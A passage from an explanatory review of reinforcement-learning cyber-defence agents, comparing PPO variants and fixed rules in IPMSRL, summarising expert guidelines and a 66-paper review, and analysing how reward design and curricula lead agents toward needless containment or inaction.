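|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| PPO with a curriculum | – | – | −0.569 |
| PPO with action masking | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| PPO with both | – | – | 0.137 |
| Fixed rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |

The fixed rules call for containing any node with an alert, starting with those next to critical equipment. They did best at the easy level, where every alert is true, and scored nearly three points lower at the hard level. Wilson and colleagues suggest false alerts as a likely reason, since the rules include no way to identify them. But the hard level also delays alerts and makes defensive actions fail, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

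Wilson and colleagues didn't measure investigation. IPMSRL has no action for examining a node, and they report rewards, not how often the agents waited or contained clean nodes. But an agent can check a node by waiting to see whether another alert comes. If a node has a 5% chance of being infected before any alert, and we ignore the delays, one alert at the hard level raises that chance to about 57%. If each step's alert is independent, a second alert then raises it to 97%, and a step without one lowers it to 25%. An agent could have learnt to wait for the second alert, but the rewards alone aren't enough to tell whether any did.

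The mask on containment works like an evidence gate that accepts alerts the agent receives without investigating. It stops the agent from containing any node without an alert, including an infected node whose alert is missing or late, but it lets the agent act on a false alert. Wilson and colleagues applied five masks together, so how much this one helped is unknown. They also point out that the mask has to stay in place after training, so a masked agent may never have learnt not to contain nodes without alerts.

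### What specialists recommend

Hicks and colleagues recommend many of the same changes in the guidelines they drew from the November 2025 workshop. These guidelines are expert judgement based on the experience that the 25 participants wrote down and discussed, and the paper doesn't test them in an experiment.

The guidelines accept a fixed attacker script for early debugging. After that, they recommend using attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies and adapt to the defender, and, where possible, training the attacker and defender against each other. Simulated users should produce harmless anomalies that interfere with detection, based on real logs if available.

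Hicks and colleagues advise building observations from sources a real defender has, with realistic noise and delay. Their example is Cyberwheel, a simulator that builds its observations from existing detection tools. They also warn against giving the agent too little information, since reducing each host to a few bits can leave it with less than a human analyst would have. If the simulator leaves out evidence, the agent's failure to examine it isn't a fault in the agent.

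The guidelines recommend a sparse reward tied to the goal over many small rewards and penalties. By itself, this could encourage needless containment, as it did in Yawning Titan. However, the guidelines define the goal as keeping the system working for its users while hosts stay uncompromised. A designer could follow both pieces of advice by giving the reward only when no host is compromised and no user has lost service. The agent would then miss the reward whenever it isolated a clean host that somebody needed.

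Hicks and colleagues also argue that average reward isn't enough to judge an agent. They recommend doing several independent training runs and recording which hosts the red agent attacks, where the blue agent acts and how often it uses each action.

McFadden and colleagues make similar recommendations based on their review of 66 papers. They advise researchers to vary parameters, layouts and attackers during training, to raise the difficulty gradually, and to test agents against strategies the agents haven't met. They also recommend comparing each agent with one that acts at random. This is useful, but it won't expose a good blind policy, which can score far better than random actions. They found that in 23 of the papers the researchers had done nothing about changes in attackers or systems over time, and that in another 13 the researchers had dealt with only some of these changes.

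Part of this advice was tested on an agent that searches websites for flaws in how they handle database queries. One version trained only on sites that don't filter their input, and the other trained on a mix of sites that do and sites that don't. Each figure is the average share of flaws found over 20 runs.

| Training sites | Filtered test sites | Unfiltered test sites |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered only | 29.8% | 88.7% |
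| Mixture | 41.1% | 88.5% |

The harder training helped on the harder sites without a measurable loss on the easier ones, though the 95% confidence intervals for the filtered sites overlap. Because this agent attacks websites, the result supports varied training in general but provides little evidence about how a defender investigates.

### Slower learning, and agents that do nothing

Harder scenarios usually take longer to learn. In IPMSRL, standard PPO came close to the best possible result at the easy level after about a million steps, but at the hard level it was still far behind the fixed rules after 2.5 million. In MiniCAGE, defenders trained against both attackers did worse against each one than defenders trained only against that attacker. Scores may therefore fall when a designer removes a shortcut, both because the agent has lost an easy way to score and because it may not yet have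 found the better policy.

A curriculum can shorten training, but it may teach the wrong habit first. At IPMSRL's easy level, every alert is true, so an agent should act on the first one. It has to unlearn this when false alerts appear. Wilson and colleagues' agents lost reward sharply at each change of level and then recovered, so they did adapt in some way. A safer curriculum might include a few false alerts from the start and use a smaller network to make early training easier, though none of these studies compares the two curricula. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) instead trains one defender across many layouts and attackers, and chooses which layouts to sample so that training needs fewer of them.

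The other risk is that the agent learns to do nothing. In the last row of the two-host table, isolating at once loses 0.25 on average, while inaction scores 0. Early training would therefore teach the agent to leave both hosts alone. Investigating first beats inaction by only 0.075, and only once the agent has learnt to use the results, so it may never discover the better policy. Sahay and colleagues' threat-hunting agent showed a partial version of this failure, letting about half of the malicious traffic through when false positives lost more reward than missed attacks.

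A penalty for attacks that succeed makes doing nothing less attractive. If a successful attack loses 1 point in the same scenario, the averages become:

| Policy | No penalty for a successful attack | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.5 |
| Isolate one host at random | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Isolate both hosts | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Look first | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Looking first now leads by 0.575, which gives training a much clearer signal. The penalty has to suit the scenario, because if it is very large, isolating both hosts becomes better than risking an unreliable look. CAGE 4 already penalises inaction heavily, and a defender that only sleeps loses about 35 times as many points as KEEP.
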